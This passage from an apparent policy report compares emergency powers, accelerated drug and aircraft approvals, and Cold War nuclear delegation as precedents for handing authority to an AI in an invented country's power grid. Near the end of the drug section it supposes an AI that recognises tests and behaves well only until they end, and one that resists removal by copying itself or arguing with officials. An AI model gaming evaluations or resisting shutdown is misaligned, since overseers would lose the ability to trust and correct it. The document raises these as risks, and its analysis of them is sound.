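Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than 130 times, against armed uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and parliamentary government resumed afterwards. The Reichstag's power to cancel decrees failed as a check in July 1930, under Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg. The Reichstag rejected a budget, the government enacted it by emergency decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag, as another article allowed, and issued a new decree. By 1932,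 presidential decrees far outnumbered laws, and the Reichstag passed only five laws that year. On 28 February 1933, with Hitler already chancellor, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended the seven rights "until further notice" and stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 had the same wording in 1930 as in 1923, but by 1930 the Reichstag could no longer form a stable governing majority, and the president was willing to dissolve it for using its veto.

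### Yearly renewals in the United States

The American law, the National Emergencies Act, was meant to stop emergencies from going on forever. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four old ones still in effect, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website, including a bank emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The act ended all four. It also made any new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and let Congress end one earlier by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature.

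That last check lasted seven years. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that Congress now in effect needs a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

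Starting an emergency is easy by comparison. The president can declare one without approval from Congress, and no law defines "emergency", as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out. The president can then renew it with a notice of a few paragraphs. On 3 November 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* extended for another year the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979. The stated reason was that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

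The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in force, including 24 that were more than ten years old. The status of about ten others is unclear because the list records neither an end nor a renewal. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 in force, and the unclear cases could easily explain the difference. One unclear case is an emergency Trump declared in 2020 over the security of the power grid. In August 2026, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) announced a new one on the same subject.

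Nobody seems to watch the deadlines very closely. The Brennan Center notes that a separate Iran emergency declared in 1995 technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because one president had renewed it early and the next renewed it at the usual time. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that earlier inquiries found no evidence that Congress had done this properly.

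Most of the 47 support economic sanctions against foreign governments and individuals, and Diamond writes that past presidents mostly kept their other emergency powers for real crises. He finds that Trump's second term has broken with this practice. At its first-year pace, it would produce six and a half times as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law as the average presidential term this century. The figures come from Diamond's own organisation, an environmental law group, and count orders that contain the word "emergency", so they are a better measure of how often presidents use the word than of how much each order did.

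His main example is the National Energy Emergency, which Trump declared on his first day back in office over a supposed energy shortage. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration was blocking wind farms. Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they do ask what a statute lets the president do in one. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down global tariffs that Trump had imposed under the sanctions law.

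### Six extensions in France

The French law gives parliament the role that Congress lost. The cabinet can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and only parliament can prolong it. President François Hollande's cabinet declared one on the night of 13 November 2015, when gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 votes to 6. Parliament extended the emergency five more times, and it ended on 1 November 2017, almost two years after it began.

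France's state of emergency nearly ended much sooner than it did. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande said he would let it expire that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by six months. After that, any politician who voted to end it risked being blamed for the next attack. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each successive extension, partly with this problem in mind.

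During the emergency, police searched more than 4,000 homes and other premises without asking a judge. Officials also confined about two dozen climate activists to their home areas during a United Nations conference in Paris, although the reason for the emergency was terrorism.

Two days before the emergency ended, a new statute put weaker versions of several of these powers into ordinary law. Officials could still have a suspect's home searched, but they now needed a judge's permission. They could still restrict a suspect's movements, but only to an area at least as large as a municipality. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent, with some changes.

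France's record can be read as a success for its law, since an elected parliament debated every extension and most of the exceptional powers ended. But a 12-day measure also permanently changed what the police may do. Both readings are fair, and the choice between them depends mainly on how much weight one gives to the requirement for a judge's permission, which was restored in 2017.

### Do the powers come back down?

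In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew largely through crises. In a war or a depression, the government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives some of them up, but it stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. This is known as the ratchet effect. Higgs argued that besides raising spending, a crisis makes firms and officials dependent on the new arrangements, leads courts to approve them, and gets the public used to them, so there is less resistance the next time.

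Some wartime measures fit his account well. American employers began withholding income tax from pay in 1943 and still do, and New York still has a remnant of wartime rent control. The emergency powers from 2001 also fit. Truthout quotes Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George W. Bush, on the orders that let the government freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. According to her, nobody decided that the system should be permanent, but the powers were renewed because letting them lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening the question was awkward.

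But many emergency powers do shrink or end after the crisis. American federal spending rose from a little under 10 percent of national income in 1940 to about 43 percent in 1944, then fell to about 11 percent by 1948. Food rationing and most price controls ended within a couple of years of the war. The emergency that Bush declared after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lasted eight weeks. Federal spending was still a point or so higher in 1948 than in 1940, but this is weak evidence for a ratchet, because governments were growing in nearly every rich country, including Sweden, which had stayed out of the war. Confirming Higgs's claim would require knowing how large the government would have become without the crisis.

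Covid-19 is the best recent test, because so many governments took similar powers at about the same time. By the end of 2022, most democracies had ended their lockdowns and curfews. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022 under its sunset clause. In the United States, the Covid-19 emergency is the only one of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended. It did so in April 2023, a month before the government had planned to end it. But Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with one about the war in Ukraine, and the Biden administration used the pandemic emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt, until the Supreme Court stopped it.

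A plausible explanation for the difference is whom each power burdens. A lockdown is unpleasant for nearly everyone, every day, and expensive for the government. Sanctions fall mostly on foreigners, and a police power to confine suspects falls on a few hundred people whom most voters will never meet. Officials find these powers useful and have little reason to give them up. No study cited here tests this explanation, but it fits the American list, where most of the long-lived emergencies involve sanctions.

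### What the statistics can establish

These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they could give a misleading picture of emergencies in general. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined yearly democracy ratings with records of declared emergencies for 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first edition of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The later edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent.

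The countries and years are the same in both editions, so the change must come from how the researchers coded the data or set up the statistical model. Neither abstract explains it. Because the figure changed so much between editions, it is better evidence that a link exists than of how strong the link is. The figure is also relative. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase during an emergency would make it 7, and the other 93 would not decline.

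The harder problem is establishing whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, and serious trouble in a country may cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. They took account of other influences such as economic development and inequality, but could not measure a president's intentions (see their summary in Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*).

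Individual countries often show both directions at once. The Israel Democracy Institute compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. It dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010, when Viktor Orbán took office, a decade before the pandemic gave him emergency powers. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had been pressuring courts and newspapers for years before the failed coup of July 2016. But the emergency that followed lasted two years, and during it he narrowly won a referendum that greatly expanded the powers of his office. It seems unlikely that he could have moved as fast without the emergency.

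Natural disasters allow a somewhat cleaner test, because governments can't cause earthquakes. Bjørnskov and Voigt studied up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on the powers this gave it, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. If these powers work as intended, countries whose governments have more of them should have fewer deaths in disasters of a given size.

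Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more emergency powers a constitution gave the government, the more people died in disasters, after allowing for the number of people affected, income, type of government and several other differences. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. In severe disasters, governments with more emergency powers also weakened people's protection from torture, killing and political imprisonment more than other governments did. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many governments use disasters for other purposes.

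The study also found that the link between generous emergency clauses and deaths was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which makes this explanation less secure. If misuse of the extra powers caused the deaths, the link should be stronger in years when governments had invoked them. The clauses may partly be a sign of something else, such as a state that concentrates power and runs its rescue services badly. Still, the study does not support the usual argument that wider powers save lives.

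Earlier findings on repression were also mixed. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments repressed less if their constitutions had emergency clauses, while Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive in those clauses were associated with more abuse. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and identified 115 as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often, but so did governments that needed the approval of a second chamber. The extra requirement may have made these governments more tempted to go around the rules, or it may simply have given them one more rule to violate.

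In South Korea, a legal limit on emergency powers worked. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and within three hours all 190 present had voted to end martial law. South Korea's constitution requires the president to comply if a majority of all members demands it, whereas a US president could have vetoed the vote. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

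### What carries over to an AI

Emergency powers usually enlarge an office that people already know. A Roman dictator had normally commanded an army as consul, and the French police had been searching homes for generations when they stopped having to ask a judge. A government that skips a stage gives wider authority to a system precisely when nobody has yet seen how it behaves with that authority. (Emergency authorisation of new drugs is closer in this respect.)

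Skipping a stage also loses the evidence that stage would have produced. Suppose the energy minister in the invented country renews her ninety-day earthquake waiver twice. After 270 days, the board knows a good deal about how the system performs after an earthquake, which it could not have learned in a quiet year. But no official has had to approve each plan before it took effect, so the board can't tell how often a careful person would have refused. When France's emergency ended, its judges could go back to reviewing searches much as before. The minister can also restore stage 2, but the board will still lack nine months of evidence about refusals.

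The ratchet effect carries over to AI better than one might expect, because it doesn't require anyone to want more power. American presidents of both parties renewed emergencies they had inherited, for much the reason Wood gives. An energy minister would be in a similar position with an AI that had brought the country through an earthquake. People would blame her if she let the waiver lapse and a blackout followed, but probably very few would notice if she renewed it. The drawbacks of renewing it would also be hard to see. A household that has been under curfew for a month knows what it has lost, but a household whose electricity comes from an insufficiently tested system notices nothing until something goes wrong. If the explanation suggested above is right, governments keep powers of this kind.

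Lührmann and Rooney's figure applies much less well to AI. They measured what elected leaders did to the courts, parliaments and newspapers that constrained them, and an AI that allocates fuel may have no comparable ambitions. The figure is more relevant to the people in charge of the AI. A president who wanted to avoid parliament could use a waiver for an AI under his control much as he would use any other emergency order.

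Rome's history is also relevant to an AI to which people have already handed off trust. The six-month limit worked while the dictator needed the cooperation of people who believed in the limit, and failed when Sulla's soldiers were in the city. If the AI only advises and officials still carry out its plans, the government can enforce a waiver's end date as usual. But if the AI controls the switches and the staff who used to run them have left, the government can enforce the date only if the AI complies or someone can still run the grid without it.

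## What happened when drugs, vaccines and aircraft were approved fast

Drug regulators have used something close to a staged handover for decades. A new drug goes first to a few dozen volunteers, then to more people only if the results so far are good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether it can go on sale. Unlike decisions about most emergency powers, these decisions concern things that hardly anyone has used before.

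Developers start with tests on cells and animals. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the human trials that follow:

| Phase | Who takes the product | What the phase is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually fewer than 100 healthy volunteers | Basic safety, and side effects as the dose rises |
| 2 | A few dozen to hundreds of volunteers | Signs that it works for a particular use, and common short-term side effects |
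| 3 | Several hundred to thousands, including people at higher risk of infection | Firmer evidence on whether it works and is safe |
| 4 | Patients, after approval | Further benefits and risks, and the best way to use it |

This order limits the damage, because a drug found to be poisonous in phase 1 harms dozens of people instead of thousands. It also limits spending. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they normally take the steps one at a time partly because the later ones are expensive, and each result helps them judge whether the next step is worth paying for. Some of the time a normal trial takes therefore protects investors rather than patients, and a government can save that time by taking on the financial risk itself.

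A regulator in a hurry can overlap checks, defer them or omit them. If it overlaps them, several run at once, but all still happen before approval. If it defers a check, it approves the product on weaker evidence and requires the rest later. If it omits a check, that check is never done. People call all three fast-tracking, but overlapping doesn't skip a stage as long as the evidence is complete when the regulator decides on approval.

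### Overlapping checks on the Covid-19 vaccines

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). In December 2020, the FDA authorised two Covid-19 vaccines, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

Vaccine companies saved time by combining trial phases or running them at the same time. Some did certain animal studies during the human trials instead of before them, or relied on data from other vaccines that used the same technology. They also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. But every company still gathered safety and antibody data from a small group before it began a large trial.

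Early manufacturing was risky because if a vaccine failed, the doses already made would be useless. In some cases the federal government took that risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It backed six candidates based on three technologies so that the programme could survive if some failed. Having several candidates probably also made it easier for the FDA to refuse any one of them.

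Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000, and half of the participants in each received a placebo. The trials' size saved time, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants catch the disease. In Pfizer's main analysis, 170 participants had caught it, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent, of cases. With a tenth as many participants, the same number of cases would have taken about ten times as long to appear. The epidemic also sped up the trials by infecting people faster. In the waiting formula, the crisis raised w, the harm from waiting, but it also raised λ, the rate at which a trial exposes a bad product.

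A larger trial can't show how long protection lasts, however, and it can still miss rare harms. If n people take a vaccine and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate r could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level (from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05). For 22,000 vaccinated people, that is about 1 in 7,000. The same arithmetic applies to an AI's clean record. An AI that has made a thousand power plans without a serious mistake could still have a true rate of 3 serious mistakes per thousand, even if next year's plans resemble last year's.

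The FDA therefore deferred some of the evidence on the vaccines too, authorising them after about two months of observing participants, while the trials continued. In April 2021, US agencies paused a third vaccine, from Janssen, because six of the almost seven million Americans who had received it had developed a rare clotting disorder. They let its use resume ten days later with a warning, and the FDA restricted it the following year. A trial of any practical size would probably have missed a risk that small.

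### The case against waiting

Congress began requiring proof that drugs work in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. By the late 1980s, people with AIDS were arguing that waiting for this proof was killing them. AIDS killed about 20,000 Americans in 1988, when only one approved drug attacked the virus. That October, about a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters.

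The activists had a strong argument. A person who expects to die within two years has little to lose if an experimental drug turns out to be dangerous, and a good drug that arrives in three years would probably come too late. For that person, w is very high and H, the harm from a mistaken approval, is fairly low. They also wanted to make this choice themselves. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases, largely in response to the AIDS crisis.

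Some of the activists later became more cautious. In 1993 a large European trial called Concorde found that giving the drug AZT to people before they had symptoms did not help them live longer, although it raised their immune cell counts, which the FDA had been using as a sign that HIV drugs worked. The next year, members of the Treatment Action Group, an offshoot of the main protest movement, asked the FDA not to rush to approve another HIV drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial. Other activists were furious. The FDA approved it quickly in 1995, and combinations that included drugs of its type soon sharply reduced AIDS deaths. The cautious activists had a good general argument, but in this case more people would probably have died if the FDA had waited.

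*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received the drugs earlier than they otherwise would have and gained about 76,000 years of life in total. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) estimates that a wider group of 911,000 patients had gained 263,000 years of life by 2022.

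In Naci and colleagues' study, three of the 90 uses produced 68 percent of the gains. About 45 percent of patients received a drug that extends life for their condition, and they gained about eleven months on average. Seventeen percent of patients received drugs for uses that later lost their approval. The early access added about $20 billion to Medicare's spending.

A rule that made every drug wait would have lost most of those years, and nobody in 2012 could have identified the three uses that mattered most. But regulators may be able to do better than chance at picking such uses. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups, who thought that a large early effect was a good sign and a small one a bad sign.

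### Approving first and confirming later

The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint. This is an early measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial to check for that benefit. The drug gets full approval if the trial succeeds, and the FDA can withdraw it if the trial fails or never takes place.

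The latest count is in Ronnebaum (2026), *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which the consultancy Precision AQ paid for. Two others cover slightly different sets of approvals: *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, and a peer-reviewed study, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*. The three counts have close enough results that the choice between them hardly matters.

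| Count | What it covers | Confirmed | Pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum | 291 approvals, 1992–2025, without vaccines or gene therapies | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 approvals, 1992–2024, with vaccines | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal* | 167 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 20% | 19% |

Most of the pending trials are not late. In the advocacy group's count, over half of the pending approvals were less than four years old. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were over a year late, one of them by nearly five years. The backlog was bigger in 2022, when federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind schedule.

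A drug's approval can be "confirmed" without proof that the drug helps patients. Mauro (2024) reports on a study of 46 cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA gave full approval to 29, although 26 of the 46 had shown no clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Only 17 did not get full approval, so at least nine got it without showing a benefit. One reason is that many confirmatory trials also use surrogate endpoints. Some trials may also understate a drug's benefit, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. The 60 percent figure therefore measures how often the FDA accepted the evidence, and the share of drugs that help patients live longer or better is probably lower.

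Regular approval isn't always stricter than accelerated approval. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. Accelerated approval at least records that the manufacturer must still provide some evidence.

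That evidence becomes harder to collect once a drug is on sale, because few patients will risk being in the comparison group if a doctor can prescribe the drug. The board in the invented country would lose its human comparison in much the same way. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that, in FDA data on cancer drugs, full approval took three years on average if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began afterwards. Some of that gap may exist because better-organised companies start their trials earlier and finish them faster.

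### Aducanumab and the law of 2022

In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen priced at $56,000 a year. The agency's outside advisers had voted against full approval because the evidence that the drug helped patients was too weak. The FDA then switched to the accelerated route, on the grounds that the drug removes a protein called amyloid from the brain.

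Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has had time to measure, but Biogen had already measured its drug's effect and the results were unconvincing. The FDA's switch to accelerated approval resembles what the board in the invented country did when it stopped counting short power cuts after seeing the AI's score. Three of the advisers resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used the accelerated route to get around the requirements for full approval.

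Medicare limited the damage by agreeing to pay for drugs of this type only if patients' results contributed to further research, with stricter conditions for aducanumab. Few patients ever took it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. It helped that a second institution, with its own budget to protect, could review the same evidence and refuse routine coverage.

In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The FDA counts a trial as under way if patients have begun to enrol, the completion date is realistic, and the company can show that it is on course to meet that date. The 2022 law also requires companies to report on their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and it gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

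The agency can make exceptions to the new rule. In September 2025 it approved a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States, although the confirmatory trial had not begun to enrol. The company, which was small, had planned to pay for that trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval. If the agency had enforced the rule, the company might not have been able to run the trial or get the drug approved.

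Companies have fought the FDA over only three withdrawals under the programme. Before the new law, the dispute over the cancer drug Avastin took 11 months, and the one over Makena, which was meant to prevent premature births, took 30 months. The only dispute since then took seven months, which is encouraging but is a single case.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA deferred much more of the evidence on 28 March 2020, when it gave emergency authorisation to the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for patients in hospital with Covid-19 who couldn't join a clinical trial. Such an authorisation requires only that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its likely risks.

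According to the FDA's (2020) memorandum reversing this decision, the evidence was mainly laboratory tests, a brief Chinese report on 100 patients that didn't specify the comparison group, and a French study of 20 patients who had not been randomly assigned to treatment. President Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics accused the agency of putting politics before science (The Nation Thailand, *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump*, 2020). The FDA also had some better reasons, since the drugs' side effects were well known from decades of use and doctors were already giving them to so many Covid-19 patients that supplies were running short for everyone else.

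The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after eleven weeks. Its reviewers had recalculated the doses and found that they were unlikely to produce the drug level that had stopped the virus in the laboratory. A randomised trial of 150 patients had found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster, and a much larger trial had found that it did not reduce deaths. Reports of serious heart problems had also continued.

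The bad approval of hydroxychloroquine ended quickly, largely because researchers elsewhere were already testing the drug in randomized trials. The large one, a British study called RECOVERY, randomly assigned about 4,700 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. If every hospital had given the drug to everyone, doctors would have gained a lot of experience with it but might still have been arguing a year later about whether it worked. It also helped that hydroxychloroquine was a cheap generic, so no company had much to lose.

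### The check that nobody made on the 737 MAX

After Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, Boeing was under pressure to compete and updated the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the updated version, the 737 MAX, in March 2017 by amending a certificate that dated from 1967.

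The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

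The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains why MCAS, a flight-control system, did not receive proper scrutiny. Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA review. The company assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction, although it had not told most of them that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten to respond to a false activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

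The FAA also lets selected Boeing employees check the company's work on the agency's behalf. In 2016 one of them asked about repeated activation and false sensor data, the two problems that later caused the crashes. Colleagues at Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and he did not report them to the FAA. The investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of those who responded thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry.

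Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. Other people also made mistakes. MCAS had activated in the same way on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and the crew saved it because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what to do, but the captain did not record the remedy in the maintenance log. Even so, a false reading from a single sensor should not have been able to endanger an airliner, whoever was flying it.

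Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the regulations. If so, the case is more worrying for a staged handover, because nobody waived or shortened a stage and all the required signatures were there, yet no independent person had properly examined the component that mattered most. The case also resembles the race model in which the side that has fallen behind takes the bigger risk, although one example can't confirm the model.

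The FAA had a chance to correct its mistake after the first crash, but it let the aircraft keep flying and ordered airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

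### Why some fast approvals went better than others

A few famous cases suggest that the number of months a regulator saves is a poor guide to whether a fast approval is safe, though they can't prove what makes one safe. The FDA cut years from the normal schedule for the Covid-19 vaccines with good results, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX was in development for more than five years and then had two fatal crashes.

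One plausible difference is whether useful evidence kept arriving after approval, as it did for the vaccines and hydroxychloroquine but not for eteplirsen. Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought the drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent of the normal level, but the agency approved it in 2016 at less than 1 percent. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirming the benefit and still sells the drug. Sarepta later won approval for similar drugs on similarly weak evidence. This may be an example of what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule.

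It also matters whether the regulator can realistically reverse the approval. Formal power to withdraw a drug is usually enough, since manufacturers complied voluntarily in 92 percent of the cases that Ronnebaum examined. But users can make a withdrawal very difficult. Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, failed to meet the main goal of its confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it full approval for some patients anyway. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that shipments stop. Parents protested, and the agency let children who could still walk have the treatment again. Their protest was understandable, since their children had a fatal disease and few other options. A town that has had no blackouts since an AI took over its grid might defend that AI just as strongly.

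The remaining difference is who wanted the approval and whether anyone else could see the evidence. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales, and a Boeing employee who checks Boeing's work has a conflict of interest. A financial interest does not by itself ruin a process, however. The vaccine manufacturers stood to make billions, but their trials compared large groups assigned at random, and FDA scientists examined the results. With MCAS, Boeing had the most to gain from approval and also controlled most of the evidence. An AI's supplier would often be in Boeing's position, as would a minister who had staked her career on the system.

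### Where an AI differs from a drug

A board that is impressed by an AI's results is relying on something like a surrogate endpoint. The results may predict how useful the system will be at a later stage, but not the harm it could do there. Avastin, for example, slowed the growth of breast cancer in early results, so the FDA approved it for that use in 2008. Four later trials failed to show that patients lived longer, partly because more of them died from the treatment, and the FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. The board's problem is harder because Avastin's side effects could at least appear in a trial, whereas some harms from an AI become possible only after it has more authority.

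A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, which is why a trial can provide evidence about later patients. An AI, however, might recognise a test and behave well only until it is over. The closest precedent among ordinary products is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. The company sold about eleven million of them before regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. But Volkswagen's software relied on fixed rules to recognise a test, and a capable AI might recognise the road test too.

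Drug trials also keep each failure small. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, doctors will usually see scattered cases and can stop prescribing it. A single AI that allocates electricity to a whole country could make the same mistake everywhere at once. The activists' best argument in 1988 was that a dying patient could accept a risk for himself. That argument applies only weakly to an AI that governs everyone, because a household cannot opt out of the national grid.

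Finally, when the FDA tries to withdraw a drug, it may face opposition from lawyers, shareholders and desperate families, but the drug itself cannot resist. An AI with enough access might interfere with its own removal, for example by copying itself elsewhere. It might also argue its case to the officials deciding whether to switch it off, who by then may be used to taking its advice.

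## Authority delegated under military rivalry

In a nuclear war, a country that delayed ten minutes could have lost most of its land-based missiles, so Cold War planners had a strong reason to decide in advance who could act without waiting for permission. A drug regulator that takes another year may leave patients without a treatment, but no enemy gains from the delay. Cold War planners gave authority to commanders, relied on warning sensors and, in air defence, let computers fire. This is the closest record of governments delegating more authority because a rival might act first, although most of those given authority were people rather than machines.

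### When the warning is shorter than the decision

Suppose a country detects incoming missiles W minutes before they land. Checking the warning and reaching the president takes C minutes, and getting the country's own missiles out of danger after the president decides takes L minutes. The president then has

W − C − L

minutes to think. If the result is negative, the attack will arrive before an ordinary decision can take effect.

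A Soviet long-range missile needed about half an hour to reach the United States. Most of the other figures here come from documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that gets government records declassified. Radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of such an attack in the 1960s, and satellites could give nearly 30 by the early 1970s. In 1975 the research organisation RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. A 1981 Pentagon report found that if submarines fired missiles at American command posts, the first attacks would come only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water. The five minutes for C are a guess.

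| Attack | W | C | L | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, seen by satellite | 30 | 5 | 7 | 18 minutes |
| Long-range missiles, seen only by radar | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 minutes |
| Submarine missiles aimed at command posts | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | None |

Experts disagreed about L, the time needed to send the order and launch. A contractor's report from the 1970s allowed 15 minutes, which would cut the time in the first row to 10 minutes and leave none in the second. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the crews needed three minutes at most.

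A government with too little time to decide can look for earlier warning, or build weapons that will survive an attack so that nobody has to decide while it is happening. It can also authorise someone closer to the weapons in advance, or let a machine do more of the checking and deciding. Delegation is probably the easiest of these, since it may take only a signed order. An AI that can attack a power grid within seconds would put its victims in the situation described in the table's last row. In the invented country, officials at stage 3 have a few hours to veto a plan, and that veto would be useless against such an attack.

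### Eisenhower's advance authorisation

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower began authorising commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, starting with the air defence of American territory. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions for carrying it out in late 1959, which Burr (2001) published once they were declassified. A few top commanders could use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. Even a non-nuclear attack on American forces abroad could qualify. The authority lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a successor.

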